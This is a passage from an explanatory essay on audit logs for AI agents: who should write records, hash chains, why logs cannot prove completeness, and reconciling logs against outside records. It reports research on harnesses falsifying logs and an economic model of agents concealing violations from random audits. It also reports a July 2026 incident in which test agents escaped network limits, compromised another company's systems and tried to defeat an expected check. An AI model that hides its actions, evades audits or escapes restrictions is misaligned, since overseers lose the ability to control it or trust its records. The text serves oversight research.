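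This sorting needs two exceptions. As with early entries, reads of confidential data need the stricter treatment even though they change nothing. And for a few tools, waiting does more harm than a missing record. If the shop's agent can block a stolen gift card, it should do so even when the log is down.

| Tool | When the log is down | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Issue a refund | Refuse | The money may not come back, and a delay does little harm |
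| Delete a customer's data | Refuse | Nobody can restore the data or check afterwards what it was |
| Send an email outside the company | Refuse | It can't be recalled and may disclose something |
| Open a confidential file | Refuse | Reading changes nothing that an investigator could find later |
| Look up an order's delivery status | Run with a gap marker | It changes nothing and exposes little |
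| Edit a draft reply | Run with a gap marker | Staff can see the change and undo it |
| Block a stolen gift card | Run with a gap marker | Waiting could cost more than the missing record |

The shop's agent needs both modes, sometimes within one complaint. Tracekit suits this better than Oathpost because it sets the mode for each class of tool, while Oathpost sets it for the role an agent works under. With Oathpost, the shop could use separate roles for refunds and lookups, or make everything fail closed and accept that the agent sometimes can't tell a customer where a parcel is.

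## Who should write the record?

In the shop's sample records, the gateway wrote the intent and outcome entries, and the harness wrote the gap marker. Several other components could have written them. Each has different information about a refund, and whoever controls a component can decide what to leave out of its log.

### Seven possible writers

Among the writers in the table, the tool server is the program that carries out a call, and the affected system is whatever the call changes. For a refund, both belong to the payment company. The tool server accepts the request, and the affected system is the company's accounts, which show the money leaving.

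| Writer | What reaches it | What doesn't | Who controls it | What its log could omit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The conversation and the results the harness passes on | Anything the harness withholds | The provider trains it, the operator instructs it | Any call at all |
| Harness | The conversation, each tool call and each response | Effects that the response doesn't mention | The operator | Refused calls, steps inside a script |
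| Gateway | Each request and response that passes through | The reason for the request, calls by other routes | The operator, often a separate team | Calls during an outage |
| Tool server | The arguments, and what it did with them | The conversation, calls to other tools | The tool's supplier | Knock-on effects in other systems |
| Authorization server | Who granted which permission, and when | Whether the agent used the permission | An identity team or outside provider | Actions that need no new permission |
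| Operating system | Programs started, files changed, network connections | The purpose of any of these, events on other machines | Whoever runs the machine | Whatever its settings exclude |
| Affected system | The change itself | The reason, and often which program used the account | Its owner, often another company | Reads, and attempts that never arrived |

None of the seven has both the reason for a call and its effect. The harness comes closest, since it holds the customer's complaint, whatever the model wrote about it, and the payment service's response. But the response is only a report of the refund. If the customer has closed the card and the bank returns the money two days later, the payment company's accounts will show the return, while the harness's record will still have the status "success". The payment company received only an order number and an amount, so nobody there knows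 that the coffee machine arrived broken.

Even when the harness keeps the log, the model writes the reason recorded in it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it acts on. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves reasoning out of its records and stores only the tool call the model proposed. It argues that reasoning varies too much between models to be stable evidence, that it raises privacy and intellectual-property problems, and that some providers may forbid customers to log it.

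An auditor who wants both the reason and the effect therefore has to combine records, and the records need enough detail to make that possible. To help explain the fourth email in the teaching example, Zhao would have the mail gateway log which program sent each message, as well as which account.

### Testing a harness's own log

In most agents today, only the harness writes the record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether someone who didn't observe the run can check that record.

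An audit of the source code of sixteen agent frameworks found none that keeps a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Three keep a log that can only be added to, but the framework writes that log itself. The other thirteen have nothing comparable. A language model read the code and had to quote the file and line for every verdict. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and also found none that passed. Human reviewers checked a sample of the audit's other findings, but not this one.

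Dai and colleagues ran five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks. Eight recreated failures from production systems, and six came from a public benchmark of software bugs. While the agents worked, the surrounding test system kept a separate log, which the researchers call a ledger. One part stored every request to the model and every reply, and the other listed every program started and every file changed. The harness could not write to either part.

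In one test, the researchers added a hash chain to a harness's log and made the harness falsify its record of 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain still verified in all 28 runs, but comparing the log with the ledger exposed every falsehood.

The hash chain's failure was predictable because the harness computed each hash from whatever it had just written, true or false. The ledger's perfect score is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers knew in advance what was false and used a single harness on short tasks.

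The later tests by Dai and colleagues are better evidence, because the checks had to work on one unfamiliar record at a time. The comparison found the alteration in 109 of 115 altered records from five harnesses. It also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered originals, mostly because of one harmless kind of mismatch. Adding more exemptions for such mismatches reduced the false alarms to one, but the researchers had written some of those exemptions after reading the records.

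They removed that doubt with 84 new runs, using another company's model and rules they had set beforehand. This time the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and never wrongly reported added content in the 84 unaltered records. It correctly reported missing content in 15 of them.

The cause was SWE-agent, a widely used harness that accepts one tool call per turn. When a model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. It rejected replies for this reason, or because of an invalid argument, in 19 of its 28 runs in this set. Nobody had tampered with the logs. The rejected calls didn't run, so the logs omit only attempts, not completed actions, but an auditor may well want to know what an agent attempted.

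To test whether a careful reader could manage without the ledger, Dai and colleagues gave the harnesses' records to three language models and to human volunteers. Each altered record had one change, made carefully enough that a strong model comparing it with the original couldn't pick the altered version more often than chance.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Unaltered records called altered |
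|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Majority of three people | 37% | 10% |

The models correctly named the fault that the agent had worked on in 74% to 91% of runs when they had the records, and in 17% or less when they had only the finished code. But they overstated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence relied on anything besides the agent's own words.

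Omissions were the hardest to detect. When asked directly about the 14 records with a missing reply, Claude called 7 unfaithful and DeepSeek called 8. But Claude also called 5 of 13 honest records unfaithful, and DeepSeek called 11 of 14 unfaithful, so their verdicts did not help. Newer models may read more carefully, but a reader can notice a missing reply only if there is some sign of it elsewhere in the log.

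### A second writer for each kind of action

Zhao proposes that every deployment designate a second writer for each class of consequential action and routinely compare the two logs. The idea comes from financial auditing, where an auditor checks whether a company's books are complete by starting from evidence the company didn't write, such as a supplier's confirmation, and looking for the matching entry. An agent's log usually has no such counterpart. Zhao also proves, under stated assumptions, that records written only by the audited party cannot establish that the party recorded everything.

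The best second writer depends on the action. It should be a component that the action has to reach and that neither the agent nor its harness can write to. For refunds, this is the payment company, which has to keep accounts anyway. For emails to outsiders, it is the mail gateway, and for confidential files, the server that stores them. Shell commands are harder because they can do almost anything, but the operating system can at least log which programs ran.

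A single additional writer may not be enough. In another test by Dai and colleagues, the harness gave the model the same false test result that it wrote in its log, so the falsehood also entered the ledger's copy of the conversation. This misled a language model that read the ledger. The ledger's list of programs still exposed the falsehood in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, because each program leaves an exit code, a number that shows whether it succeeded. But an exit code is limited evidence. If a harness misreports what the last program of a session printed, the ledger contains nothing else to check the claim against.

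### What can go wrong with a second writer?

The ledger's core took about 230 lines of code, plus 15 to 26 lines for each harness's format. The researchers' version took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked, though 1.08 times would have been enough. The shop would need even less for its refunds, since the payment company's records already exist. The larger burden is probably the time people spend on mismatches. If the shop had started with the rules that flagged 37 of 115 honest records, its staff might soon have stopped investigating mismatches.

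A second log can leak customer data, just like the first. Zhao would keep only the fields needed to decide whether the agent followed the rule, and would limit who can read them and for how long. The payment company already has the amount and the order number, so using its records exposes almost nothing new. A ledger of every message to and from the model is much more intrusive, and the shop doesn't need one to count refunds.

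Adding a separate program to write the record can create a new point of failure. In the *Hearsay* tests, the program that logged the model's traffic was also the agent's only way out to the network. This made the program hard to bypass, but the agent would have stopped if it had stopped. As with any other log, an operator who adds such a program must choose whether to refuse calls or let them run unrecorded when it fails. There is no extra risk of this kind if the action already depends on the second writer. For example, the shop can't issue refunds anyway when the payment service is down.

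The most serious objection is that one operator may run both writers. If the shop controls the harness and the gateway, a dishonest manager could delete the record of a refund from both logs, so a customer who suspects the shop would learn little from the two logs agreeing. Two logs under one operator are still worth having because they catch accidents, which explain most of the missing records described so far. SWE-agent's gaps were found this way.

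An outside company can sometimes supply the missing independence. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls in one set of runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. An operator can't edit those copies, but they cover only the traffic with the model, and the provider isn't an outsider when it runs its own agents. When Claude sent the false murder tip during Anthropic's own test, for example, the independent record was the one on the police website.

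*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) suggests a different source of independence, a protected chip that measures the software writing the agent's log. The paper compares this log with aircraft records. A flight recorder's reliability doesn't depend on the crew, because the manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it, but an agent's own evidence is more like a logbook that the crew writes. The proposal keeps that logbook and uses the chip to let an outside examiner check that the operator hasn't swapped the logging program for another. This would rule out one kind of cheating, but a refund that bypassed the logging program would still go unrecorded, even if the program was unmodified.

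Some products offer an outside witness instead. *halo-record*, an open-source package that a company puts inside its agent, writes a hash-chained entry for each action, with the arguments hashed and summarised. A witness periodically receives the number of entries and the newest hash, but none of the contents. If the company later deletes unfavourable entries and rebuilds the chain, the new chain won't match what the witness holds.

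The witness adds valuable protection against later deletion, which is a matter of integrity, but it cannot detect an entry that was never written. It only receives a count of the entries that exist, so if the package never wrote an entry for a refund, the witness confirms a count that was too low from the start. The project's own page distinguishes integrity from completeness, but it overstates the witness's role by calling the comparison with the witness a "completeness verdict".

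Zorz (2026) points out in *Halo-record* that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. Brian Kuan, who wrote the package, plans to fund it by running a hosted witness service. He told Zorz that vendors adopt the package "because it closes deals", but that most users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out. The package gives an assessor something to examine but doesn't certify anything about an agent's conduct.

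### Would more checking make agents hide more?

A second log helps only if somebody checks it, and an agent that expects a check may try to hide what it did. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyses this problem with a theoretical economic model, but does not measure how real agents respond to audits.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. The AI provider audits at random and penalises the violations it finds. Fines for people can only usefully go so high, because nobody can pay more than they own. A provider can make an agent's penalty much larger, because the penalty is part of the agent's training objective. Large penalties should then allow the provider to audit rarely.

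Concealment complicates this. Suppose a violation is worth *g* to the agent, concealing it costs *k*, an audit then detects it with probability *d*, and the penalty is *S*. The agent is better off behaving if the audit probability *p* satisfies

*p* ≥ (*g* − *k*) / (*d* × *S*)

for every way of concealing that is open to it. With invented numbers, let the gain be 100 and the penalty 1,000:

| What the agent can do | Cost of concealment | Chance that an audit detects it | Audit rate needed to deter it |
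|---|---|---|---|
| Hide nothing | 0 | 100% | 10% |
| Hide part of the evidence | 20 | 50% | 16% |
| Erase all the evidence | 60 | 0% | No rate is enough |

The figures in this paragraph leave out the last row. If the provider audits 3% of the time, violating openly is worth 100 − 30 = 70 to the agent, and hiding part of the evidence is worth 80 − 15 = 65. The agent therefore violates openly, and the provider catches 3% of its violations. If the provider audits 5% of the time, violating openly is worth 50 and hiding part of the evidence is worth 55. The agent now hides part of the evidence, and the provider catches only 2.5% of its violations. The provider catches fewer violations by auditing more, and it deters this agent only when the audit rate reaches 16%.

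Raising the penalty to 10,000 would fix that case, because auditing 1.6% of the time would then be enough. But no penalty helps in the last row, where the agent never faces it and keeps a net gain of 40. This is why Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent only if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it. They also require that the agent can't find out in advance whether an audit is coming, and that the penalty can exceed the reward for the task. If agents can erase the evidence easily, the provider has to make violations less attractive, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder.

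How hard it is for an agent to hide an action from its operator depends largely on who writes the record. A coding agent that can edit the harness's log file might erase an entry with little effort. If the entry is for a payment and the payment company also keeps a record, the agent would have to break into that company's systems to remove it.

It is uncertain how far this applies to real agents, because the model assumes an agent that weighs gains against penalties and knows the odds of an audit. Gans and Holden acknowledge that a stated penalty may not change a trained model's preferences, and that concealment may take none of the agent's own resources if it uses the provider's computers.

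They apply the model to a July 2026 incident in which expected oversight led to concealment. Agents in OpenAI's internal security tests escaped their network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept attacking because they expected a check on how they had obtained the answers and wanted to defeat it. OpenAI's grader made no such check.

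It is a weaker example of erased evidence, because Gans and Holden find that the evidence of the main violation survived the attempts to alter it that investigators observed. They argue that the penalty was too small, since an agent could lose only the credit for the task, and that agents had an incentive to learn about the grader because it was fixed in advance. However, Kuan told Zorz that the intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over five days and that, by Hugging Face's own account, only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

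### When the agents belong to different companies

Suppose the shop's agent forwards the complaint about the coffee machine to the manufacturer's agent. The manufacturer's agent refunds the customer 450 dollars under the warranty, and so does the shop's. Each company's log is complete and shows one proper refund, but neither shows that the customer was refunded twice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* makes the general point that when agents hand work to each other, no single log holds the whole chain of reasoning, even if every agent's own log is clear.

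Within one system, each party can be responsible for the part of record-keeping it controls. The developers of each agent build logging that captures its calls and their results. The company that deploys the agent configures the logging and protects the logs. Whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that assigns tasks to the agents, has to make sure that the separate logs fit together, including logs from different companies.

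In the coffee machine case, it is not clear who has that last duty, because the two agents only exchanged messages. The companies would have to assign it by contract before one agent passes the first complaint to the other. The contract would need to set a shared call id, what each side records when it accepts a task, and how long each side keeps the records. The manufacturer's agent should also identify itself as an agent acting at the shop's request, with a permission that covers only this task. The companies also need a rule on whether that permission expires if the customer's session ends before the agent acts.

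*Agent Flight Recorder* has a field for this situation. When one agent accepts work from another, the accepting agent's entry stores the requesting agent's identity, the hash of the matching entry in the requesting agent's log, and the limits of the authority granted. If the agents belong to different companies, the requesting side should also sign a token that states those limits. If the shop had asked the manufacturer only to inspect the machine, the token would show that the refund went beyond the request.

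The design also addresses the possibility that neither company trusts the other's server. At regular intervals, the recorder publishes a 32-byte fingerprint of its recent entries on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that neither company controls. Anyone who later receives an entry and a short proof can check the entry against the fingerprint. With one fingerprint per 100 entries, the projected cost is $2.30 for 100,000 entries on one of the cheaper networks. In a simulated dispute between two organisations, plain logs were enough to settle the question, but the blockchain also let an outsider verify the answer without trusting either side's key or server. The designers say a cheaper service may be better for companies that already share an auditor they both trust.

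The fingerprint doesn't contain the entry, so if the manufacturer loses its records or refuses to hand them over, the blockchain proves only that some record existed. An operator can also delay publication, and the recorder has nothing to publish about an action that bypassed it. The designers suggest protected hardware to make bypassing the recorder harder, but they haven't built it.

Better records would show which company's agent asked for what and which one paid, but not who should bear the loss of the extra 450 dollars. Zhao treats legal responsibility as a separate judgement and leaves chains of delegating agents to future work, so for now the shop and the manufacturer would have to rely on their contract.

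## Can a hash chain or signature show that a record is missing?

If the shop and the manufacturer argue over who owes whom 450 dollars, each may produce its log as proof that its agent did nothing else. Operators usually protect such logs with a hash chain, and often add signatures. A hash chain can show that someone carelessly removed an entry from the middle, but by itself it can't show that the newest entries are missing. Adding more cryptography to the log can't reveal a refund that nobody recorded.

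### Five refunds in a chain

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any data into a 32-byte value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

*h*<sub>*i*</sub> = SHA-256(*h*<sub>*i*−1</sub> || *e*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *e*<sub>*i*</sub> is the *i*-th entry, || means joining two pieces of data end to end, and *h*<sub>0</sub> is a fixed starting value. Suppose the shop's log holds five refunds:

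```
e1  refund 120.00    h1 = SHA-256(h0 || e1)
e2  refund  35.00    h2 = SHA-256(h1 || e2)
e3  refund 450.00    h3 = SHA-256(h2 || e3)
e4  refund  60.00    h4 = SHA-256(h3 || e4)
e5  refund  89.00    h5 = SHA-256(h4 || e5)
```

To verify the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from *h*<sub>0</sub> and compares it with the stored one.

If someone changes 450 to 45 in entry 3 and nothing else, the recomputed *h*<sub>3</sub> doesn't match the stored one and verification fails. But the formula contains no secret, so anyone who can write to the log can replace *h*<sub>3</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub> and *h*<sub>5</sub> in turn with newly computed values, and the false chain verifies.

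If someone **deletes entry 3**, an auditor who recomputes *h*<sub>4</sub> from *h*<sub>2</sub> gets a different value from the stored one, which depends on *h*<sub>3</sub>. Again, a forger can avoid this mismatch by rebuilding the rest of the chain. If the entries contain sequence numbers, the auditor can still detect the deletion from the gap in 1, 2, 4, 5, unless the forger also renumbers the entries.

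**Deleting entries 4 and 5** requires no rebuilding. The three remaining entries still verify, and they are numbered 1 to 3 as expected. This is called truncation, and the asynchronous-commit test showed that a crash can cause it as easily as a forger can.

An external anchor reveals all of these. If the shop's outside accountant received *h*<sub>5</sub> on the day of the fifth refund, no altered or shortened chain will end in that value.

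**The entry was never written.** Now suppose the agent also refunded 300 dollars between entries 3 and 4, and nothing recorded it. The writer computed *h*<sub>4</sub> from *h*<sub>3</sub> as usual, numbered the entries 1 to 5 and sent *h*<sub>5</sub> to the accountant. Every check passes because the log has not changed since the writer made it.

| What someone did | Chain alone | With sequence numbers | With *h*<sub>5</sub> held outside |
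|---|---|---|---|
| Changed entry 3 only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Changed entry 3 and rebuilt the hashes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Deleted entry 3 only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Deleted entry 3 and rebuilt the hashes | Passes | Fails, unless the forger renumbers | Fails |
| Deleted entries 4 and 5 | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Never wrote an entry for one refund | Passes | Passes | Passes |

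The last row has a partial exception. If the harness numbers each call and a separate collector chains whatever arrives, an entry that a full buffer drops on the way leaves a gap in the numbers. There would be no gap if the collector numbered entries on arrival. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes a stronger arrangement, in which the operator signs the records, an independent custodian runs the log, and the rules for accepting records include "sequence completeness". That term slightly overstates what the rule can detect, because an action that never gets a number leaves no gap.

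### What an anchor leaves open

An anchor protects only the entries that existed when someone made it. If the accountant had received *h*<sub>3</sub> and nothing since, anyone with access could still delete entries 4 and 5 undetected. In the exports described in *No Decision Without a Record*, up to several hundred of the newest entries had no signed checkpoint yet, and even a checkpoint needs a copy outside the operator's control. A busy company might log several hundred entries in seconds. If the shop logged only its forty refunds a month and anchored every hundredth entry, an entry could go unanchored for two and a half months, so it should anchor daily instead.

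Where the anchor is kept matters too. Sharif recommends outside timestamps for agents at higher trust levels. A timestamping authority signs the time it received a record's hash, which is good evidence that the record existed by then. But the authority returns the signed token to the operator, who can delete it along with the record, so the token works as an anchor only if someone else keeps a copy.

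Another weakness of Sharif's format is that no hash in the chain covers the newest record, because each record stores the previous record's hash but not its own. Someone could change the newest record and the chain would still verify, unless that record was signed.

None of this takes much time. Sharif puts hashing at about 0.01 milliseconds per record, signing at 1 or 2 milliseconds, and getting an outside timestamp at 50 to 200 milliseconds, which operators can reduce by sending records in batches.

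### Signatures, trees and public logs

The writer signs each entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. This stops a forger who has access to the database but not the key from rebuilding the chain. It doesn't stop the writer, who can sign a new version of the history. Signatures on individual entries don't reveal truncation either, since the remaining entries still have valid signatures.

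*No Decision Without a Record* traces hash-chained audit logs back to at least a 1999 paper by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey. Di Ma and Gene Tsudik named the truncation attack in 2009 while working on compact forward-secure logs, in which someone who steals the current signing key can't forge earlier entries.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach addressed a different problem in the same year. To check that a simple chain includes his refund, a customer needs every later entry, including other people's. Crosby and Wallach's history tree arranges the hashes in a Merkle tree, the structure described earlier for hiding fields. In a log of a million entries, a proof that one entry is present takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's, so an auditor who kept yesterday's root can detect deletions without downloading the log.

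Certificate Transparency, which dates from 2013, uses such trees for public logs of the certificates that identify websites. The operator of a log answers each submission with a signed promise to include the certificate within a fixed time. If the certificate never appears, the signed promise is proof that the operator broke it. This reveals a missing record only if somebody submitted it. These logs are close to complete because major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises, so there is little point in issuing one without logging it. The equivalent for the shop would be a payment service that refuses any refund without a receipt from the log.

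Several Internet-Drafts propose transparency logs for agents. *The Agent Record* (2026) describes an append-only log for each agent, countersigned by witnesses. *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026) accurately describes the benefit of transparency as making a record's existence "later un-deniable", but this applies only to records that were created.

Hood (2026) goes further in *AGTP-LOG*, arguing that an agent can't "forge, alter, or omit" its own trail because it doesn't control the log operator's signing key. An agent would need that key to forge or alter a record, but not to omit one. The argument is more plausible for the events Hood has in mind, such as creating an agent or revoking its identity, because the platform that signs the statements presumably takes part in those events. It wouldn't apply to a refund sent by a route that bypasses the platform. The platform could also omit an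 event. *AGTP-LOG* relies on outside monitors to notice an operator who publishes inconsistent versions of the tree, but they would find no inconsistency if an event were missing from every version.

### Two histories, one log

Better cryptography will not fix the last row of the table, as Zhao shows in a short proof. Suppose there are two possible histories of the same month. In the first, the agent issued 39 refunds, staff approved each one, and the log has 39 entries. The second is the same, except that the agent also issued a fortieth refund, which nobody approved or recorded. The two logs are byte-for-byte identical, including their signatures.

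A procedure that reads only this log can judge the claim "staff approved every refund" to be "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". Zhao calls a procedure sound if it never returns "supported" when the claim is false or "contradicted" when it is true. Because the log is the same for both histories, the procedure must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound procedure must return "undecidable", which proves the lemma.

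Three corollaries follow:

- **Coverage.** Suppose an unapproved refund could always have happened without changing any independent record that the procedure reads. Then the procedure can never answer "supported".
- **Authorization.** The same holds if the independent records don't show that a person approved each refund with its amount. An approval that only the agent's side recorded isn't enough, because in some other history the log is the same and nobody approved anything.
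- **Integrity.** Signatures, hash chains and even independent checkpoints of the entries that the audited party submits can't justify "supported". The missing refund changes neither the entries nor the checkpoint.

The proof does little more than carefully define omission, but it is useful. Without studying the cryptography, a buyer can apply it to any product that works only on submitted entries. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what records of decisions must preserve, already relies on the result.

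### Are the assumptions realistic?

Zhao assumes that the audited party (the agent and the team that runs it) may leave out actions but never records one that didn't happen. Real logs do contain such entries. Intent entries can describe calls that never ran, and the harness in the *Hearsay* tests added text the model had never produced. The lemma and corollaries hold without this assumption, because a party that can also invent entries has more ways to make two histories look alike. The assumption matters when an auditor wants to use an entry as evidence against the company, since a refund that appears only in the agent's log may never have been issued.

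Independent writers, by contrast, are assumed to be honest and accurate, and to keep records that the audited party can't tamper with. Zhao's examples are a mail gateway and an authorization server run by other teams at the same firm. This separation protects fairly well against a faulty agent, but much less against a manager who supervises all three teams. Accuracy isn't guaranteed either, as the Copilot log showed. These failures again don't affect the impossibility results, but they weaken the positive verdicts, which depend on trusting the second record.

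The assumption I expect to fail first in practice is that every approval under a signed-in account comes from the account's holder. People share passwords and leave sessions open. An agent that works in an employee's browser might be able to press the approval button itself, and the authorization server would then log it as a genuine approval by that employee.

The coverage corollary applies only if an unapproved refund could happen without changing an independent record. Engineers can try to remove that condition. If the payment service accepts refunds only from the gateway, and a separate team runs the gateway and its log, a refund can no longer be hidden, so the corollary doesn't apply.

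"Sound" is a strict standard, because a sound procedure is never wrong. Auditors normally accept less than certainty, and Zhao deliberately leaves out sampling and which errors are too small to matter. If the shop's logging software has passed thousands of crash tests and nobody has a motive to hide refunds, a clean log is probably complete. That confidence comes from the tests and from what the auditor knows about the shop, not from the hashes.

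### Why one refund can settle the matter

One authenticated refund without an approval is enough to refute the shop's claim, provided the approval log is complete for the period. Under Zhao's assumptions, in every history that fits the records, the agent issued that refund and nobody approved it, so "contradicted" is correct no matter what else is missing from the agent's log.

Proving that an approval was never given requires a complete approval log. If the log has lost an hour of entries, the approval might have been among them. A violation of a rule against refunds above 500 dollars can be proved without a complete log, since one authenticated record of a 600-dollar refund is enough.

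Supporting the claim is harder, and Zhao calls the corollaries only necessary conditions. Even a second record that matches the agent's log exactly is not enough if the agent could have bypassed both.

A company's own log is better evidence against the company than for it. An entry showing an unapproved refund is an admission, but the absence of such an entry does little to clear the company, because a dishonest company would also hand over a log without one.

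### Can the writer sign that nothing is missing?

The November 2026 revision of *Agent Audit Trail* adds signed completeness statements, according to *No Decision Without a Record*. In the August revision, Sharif already recommended something similar, a close record at the end of each session. This record must contain a hash computed from the hashes of the earlier records and should also give the number of records.

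If someone truncates a session by deleting the last two refunds but leaves the close record, the count and the hash no longer match the remaining records. If the close record is deleted too, the session is "orphaned", and monitoring software should notice. But a crash also leaves an orphaned session, and the draft tells the monitoring software to add a substitute close record that gives crash recovery as the trigger. A forger could therefore pass off a deletion as a crash, so an auditor should compare the refunds around every orphaned session with the payment company's records.

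Deleting a whole session is even easier. Each session has its own chain, which isn't linked to the others, so the remaining sessions still verify. Sharif suggests storing the session hashes in a separate append-only system, which would reveal the deletion if the session had closed and its hash had reached that system. A signed statement of the month's total sessions and calls would also help reveal the deletion if an outsider held it.

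None of these statements covers a refund that the writer never recorded, because the writer also leaves it out of the count. The lemma applies to a signed count as well as to the entries. The same statement is consistent with a month of 39 refunds and a month of 40, even if the signer believes it is correct.

A signature does make the signer answerable for the count. If the shop signs a count of 39 refunds and the payment company's records later show 40, the shop can't say it was still updating its books. Financial auditors similarly ask managers to confirm in writing that they have disclosed every transaction, but don't treat this written confirmation as sufficient evidence by itself.

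A completeness statement is more credible when it comes from a component that the agent doesn't control and covers only what that component handled. In an Internet-Draft by Sato, the component that enforces the rules signs what the draft calls a "complete" record of every governance event when a session closes. That component can identify the events it handled, but it can't account for calls that bypassed it. *Record Sufficiency* describes evidence records that list both the claims they support and the claims they don't, and completeness statements would benefit from a similar list. For example, the shop's gateway could state that it logged every request it received, and that its log doesn't cover refunds sent by other routes.

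K. Zhang's Internet-Draft *What an Agent Audit Record Can and Cannot Establish* addressed the underlying problem a month before Sharif's November revision. According to *No Decision Without a Record*, the draft states that "no check of records can answer" whether a log covers everything it should. Taken literally, this is slightly too strong, because comparing two logs can show that one is incomplete, as the fortieth refund in the payment company's log would. But Zhang is right that checking records can't show that a log is complete. The shop would have to know that the agent had no other way to move money, which it can learn only by examining who holds the keys to the payment service and which routes its network allows.

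## How can an unrecorded action be found?

Checking a log can't show that it is complete, but the shop can look for particular refunds missing from its log. The simplest methods need only that log. Others can find refunds that left no trace in it, but they need a second log, access to the system that the agent changed, or a sensor on the agent's machine.

### Clues inside the log

After a restart, the gateway searches for intent entries without outcomes. This search is also useful as a routine check, provided it skips calls recent enough to still be running. The check should also look for outcomes without intents. These mean that the gateway lost the intent entry or never stored it, so it may not be waiting for the disk write to finish before it calls the tool.

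This search only finds calls that the gateway began to record. A refund that never passed through the gateway has neither entry.

Nian and colleagues raise the same problem for whole stages of a session. A log with no approval stage may mean that nobody asked for approval, or that the harness failed to record the request. They suggest that telling these cases apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each stage, but leave the problem open. The shop's harness could write "approval not required" whenever it skips that stage, so a log with no entry about approval would always indicate a fault.

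A gap in the sequence numbers is a second clue that a call is missing, and the entries on either side show roughly when the agent made it. The call's arguments are missing too, so the shop needs another source to learn whether the call was a refund.

As in the hash-chain examples, gaps in the numbering don't reveal entries lost from the end of a session or calls that never received a number. An agent that runs as several programs needs a separate number series for each, and the auditor must know where each series starts. If the first surviving entry is number 5, four earlier entries may be missing, or the harness may have started counting at 5.

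Some gaps in the numbering are harmless. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, the numbers covered every request to the tools, including requests that changed nothing, so a gap could be a missing record of a lookup. PostgreSQL's built-in counters also skip a number whenever a program takes one and then cancels the transaction.

### Comparing two logs

Reconciliation means matching two separately written logs in both directions. For the shop's refunds, the second log is the payment company's record:

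1. **Fix the scope and period.** The auditor decides which actions count before looking at either log, for example "refunds issued through the agent's account in November". Both logs must be able to contain every action in scope.
2. **Match on call id.** The auditor pairs entries that have the same id, uses each entry only once, and compares the order and amount within each pair.
3. **List the entries present in only one log.**
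4. **Resolve each of them.** The auditor looks for evidence outside the two entries, such as the payment service's answer to a query, and leaves the case open if nothing settles it.

In outline:

```
shop = refunds in the shop's log, by call id
pay  = refunds in the payment company's records, by call id

only_pay  = ids in pay but not in shop    # perhaps unrecorded
only_shop = ids in shop but not in pay    # perhaps never issued
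differ    = ids in both, with different orders or amounts
```

Comparing totals can miss an unrecorded action. If the shop's log and the payment company's log each list forty refunds, the shop's log could still be missing one real refund and include one that never happened.

| Result | Harmless explanations | Serious explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the payment company's records | A staff member issued the refund | The agent used an unlogged route, or the log lost the entry |
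| Only in the shop's log | The service refused the refund, or the request never arrived | Somebody invented the entry |
| In both, with different amounts | The service issued a partial refund | Somebody altered the entry |

Matching on call id works only if the payment company stores the id, so the gateway should send it with each request. Ordinary software should generate the id, because a model might repeat one or leave it out. Without a shared id, the auditor has to match refunds by their effects. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* found that this can pair records of different actions that had the same effect. For example, two $35 refunds on the same day would be easy to confuse.

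An experiment by Dai and colleagues shows why each entry in the outside ledger should support only one entry in an agent's record. A language model added 100 false entries to agents' records, in two rounds of 50, and tried to get them past the comparison with the ledger. The original check caught all 65 entries with new wording but passed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because the ledger contained that sentence. A stricter version that enforced the one-entry limit caught all 50 in the second round. It also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness, where the original check had flagged none.

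### False alarms

Retries can make one refund look like several. If the harness sends a request three times after network errors, the gateway may log three attempts while the payment company issues one refund. The auditor should group attempts by call id before matching, because grouping them by amount could hide a real double refund.

**Clock differences** can place two records of the same action on opposite sides of the period's start or end. The shop's log might date a refund 23:59:58 on 30 November, while the payment company dates it 00:00:03 on 1 December. A search limited to November would then find it in only one log. The auditor can avoid this by exporting an extra day on either side and matching the records before applying the date limits. Clocks can disagree even on one computer. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* set aside 4 of 420 runs on a laptop because two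 clocks were more than half a second apart.

**Shared accounts** put other people's actions in the second log. If staff issue refunds through the agent's account, the payment company's records will include refunds that don't belong in the agent's log.

A mismatch can also come from a badly chosen scope. Most of the 37 honest records that Dai and colleagues initially flagged contained output from a session's last tool. The harness never sends that output back to the model, so a ledger of traffic with the model couldn't contain it. The researchers exempted such entries based on their position in the record, not their content. This rule is sensible, but a real discrepancy in an exempted entry could go unnoticed.

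### Who sent the fourth email?
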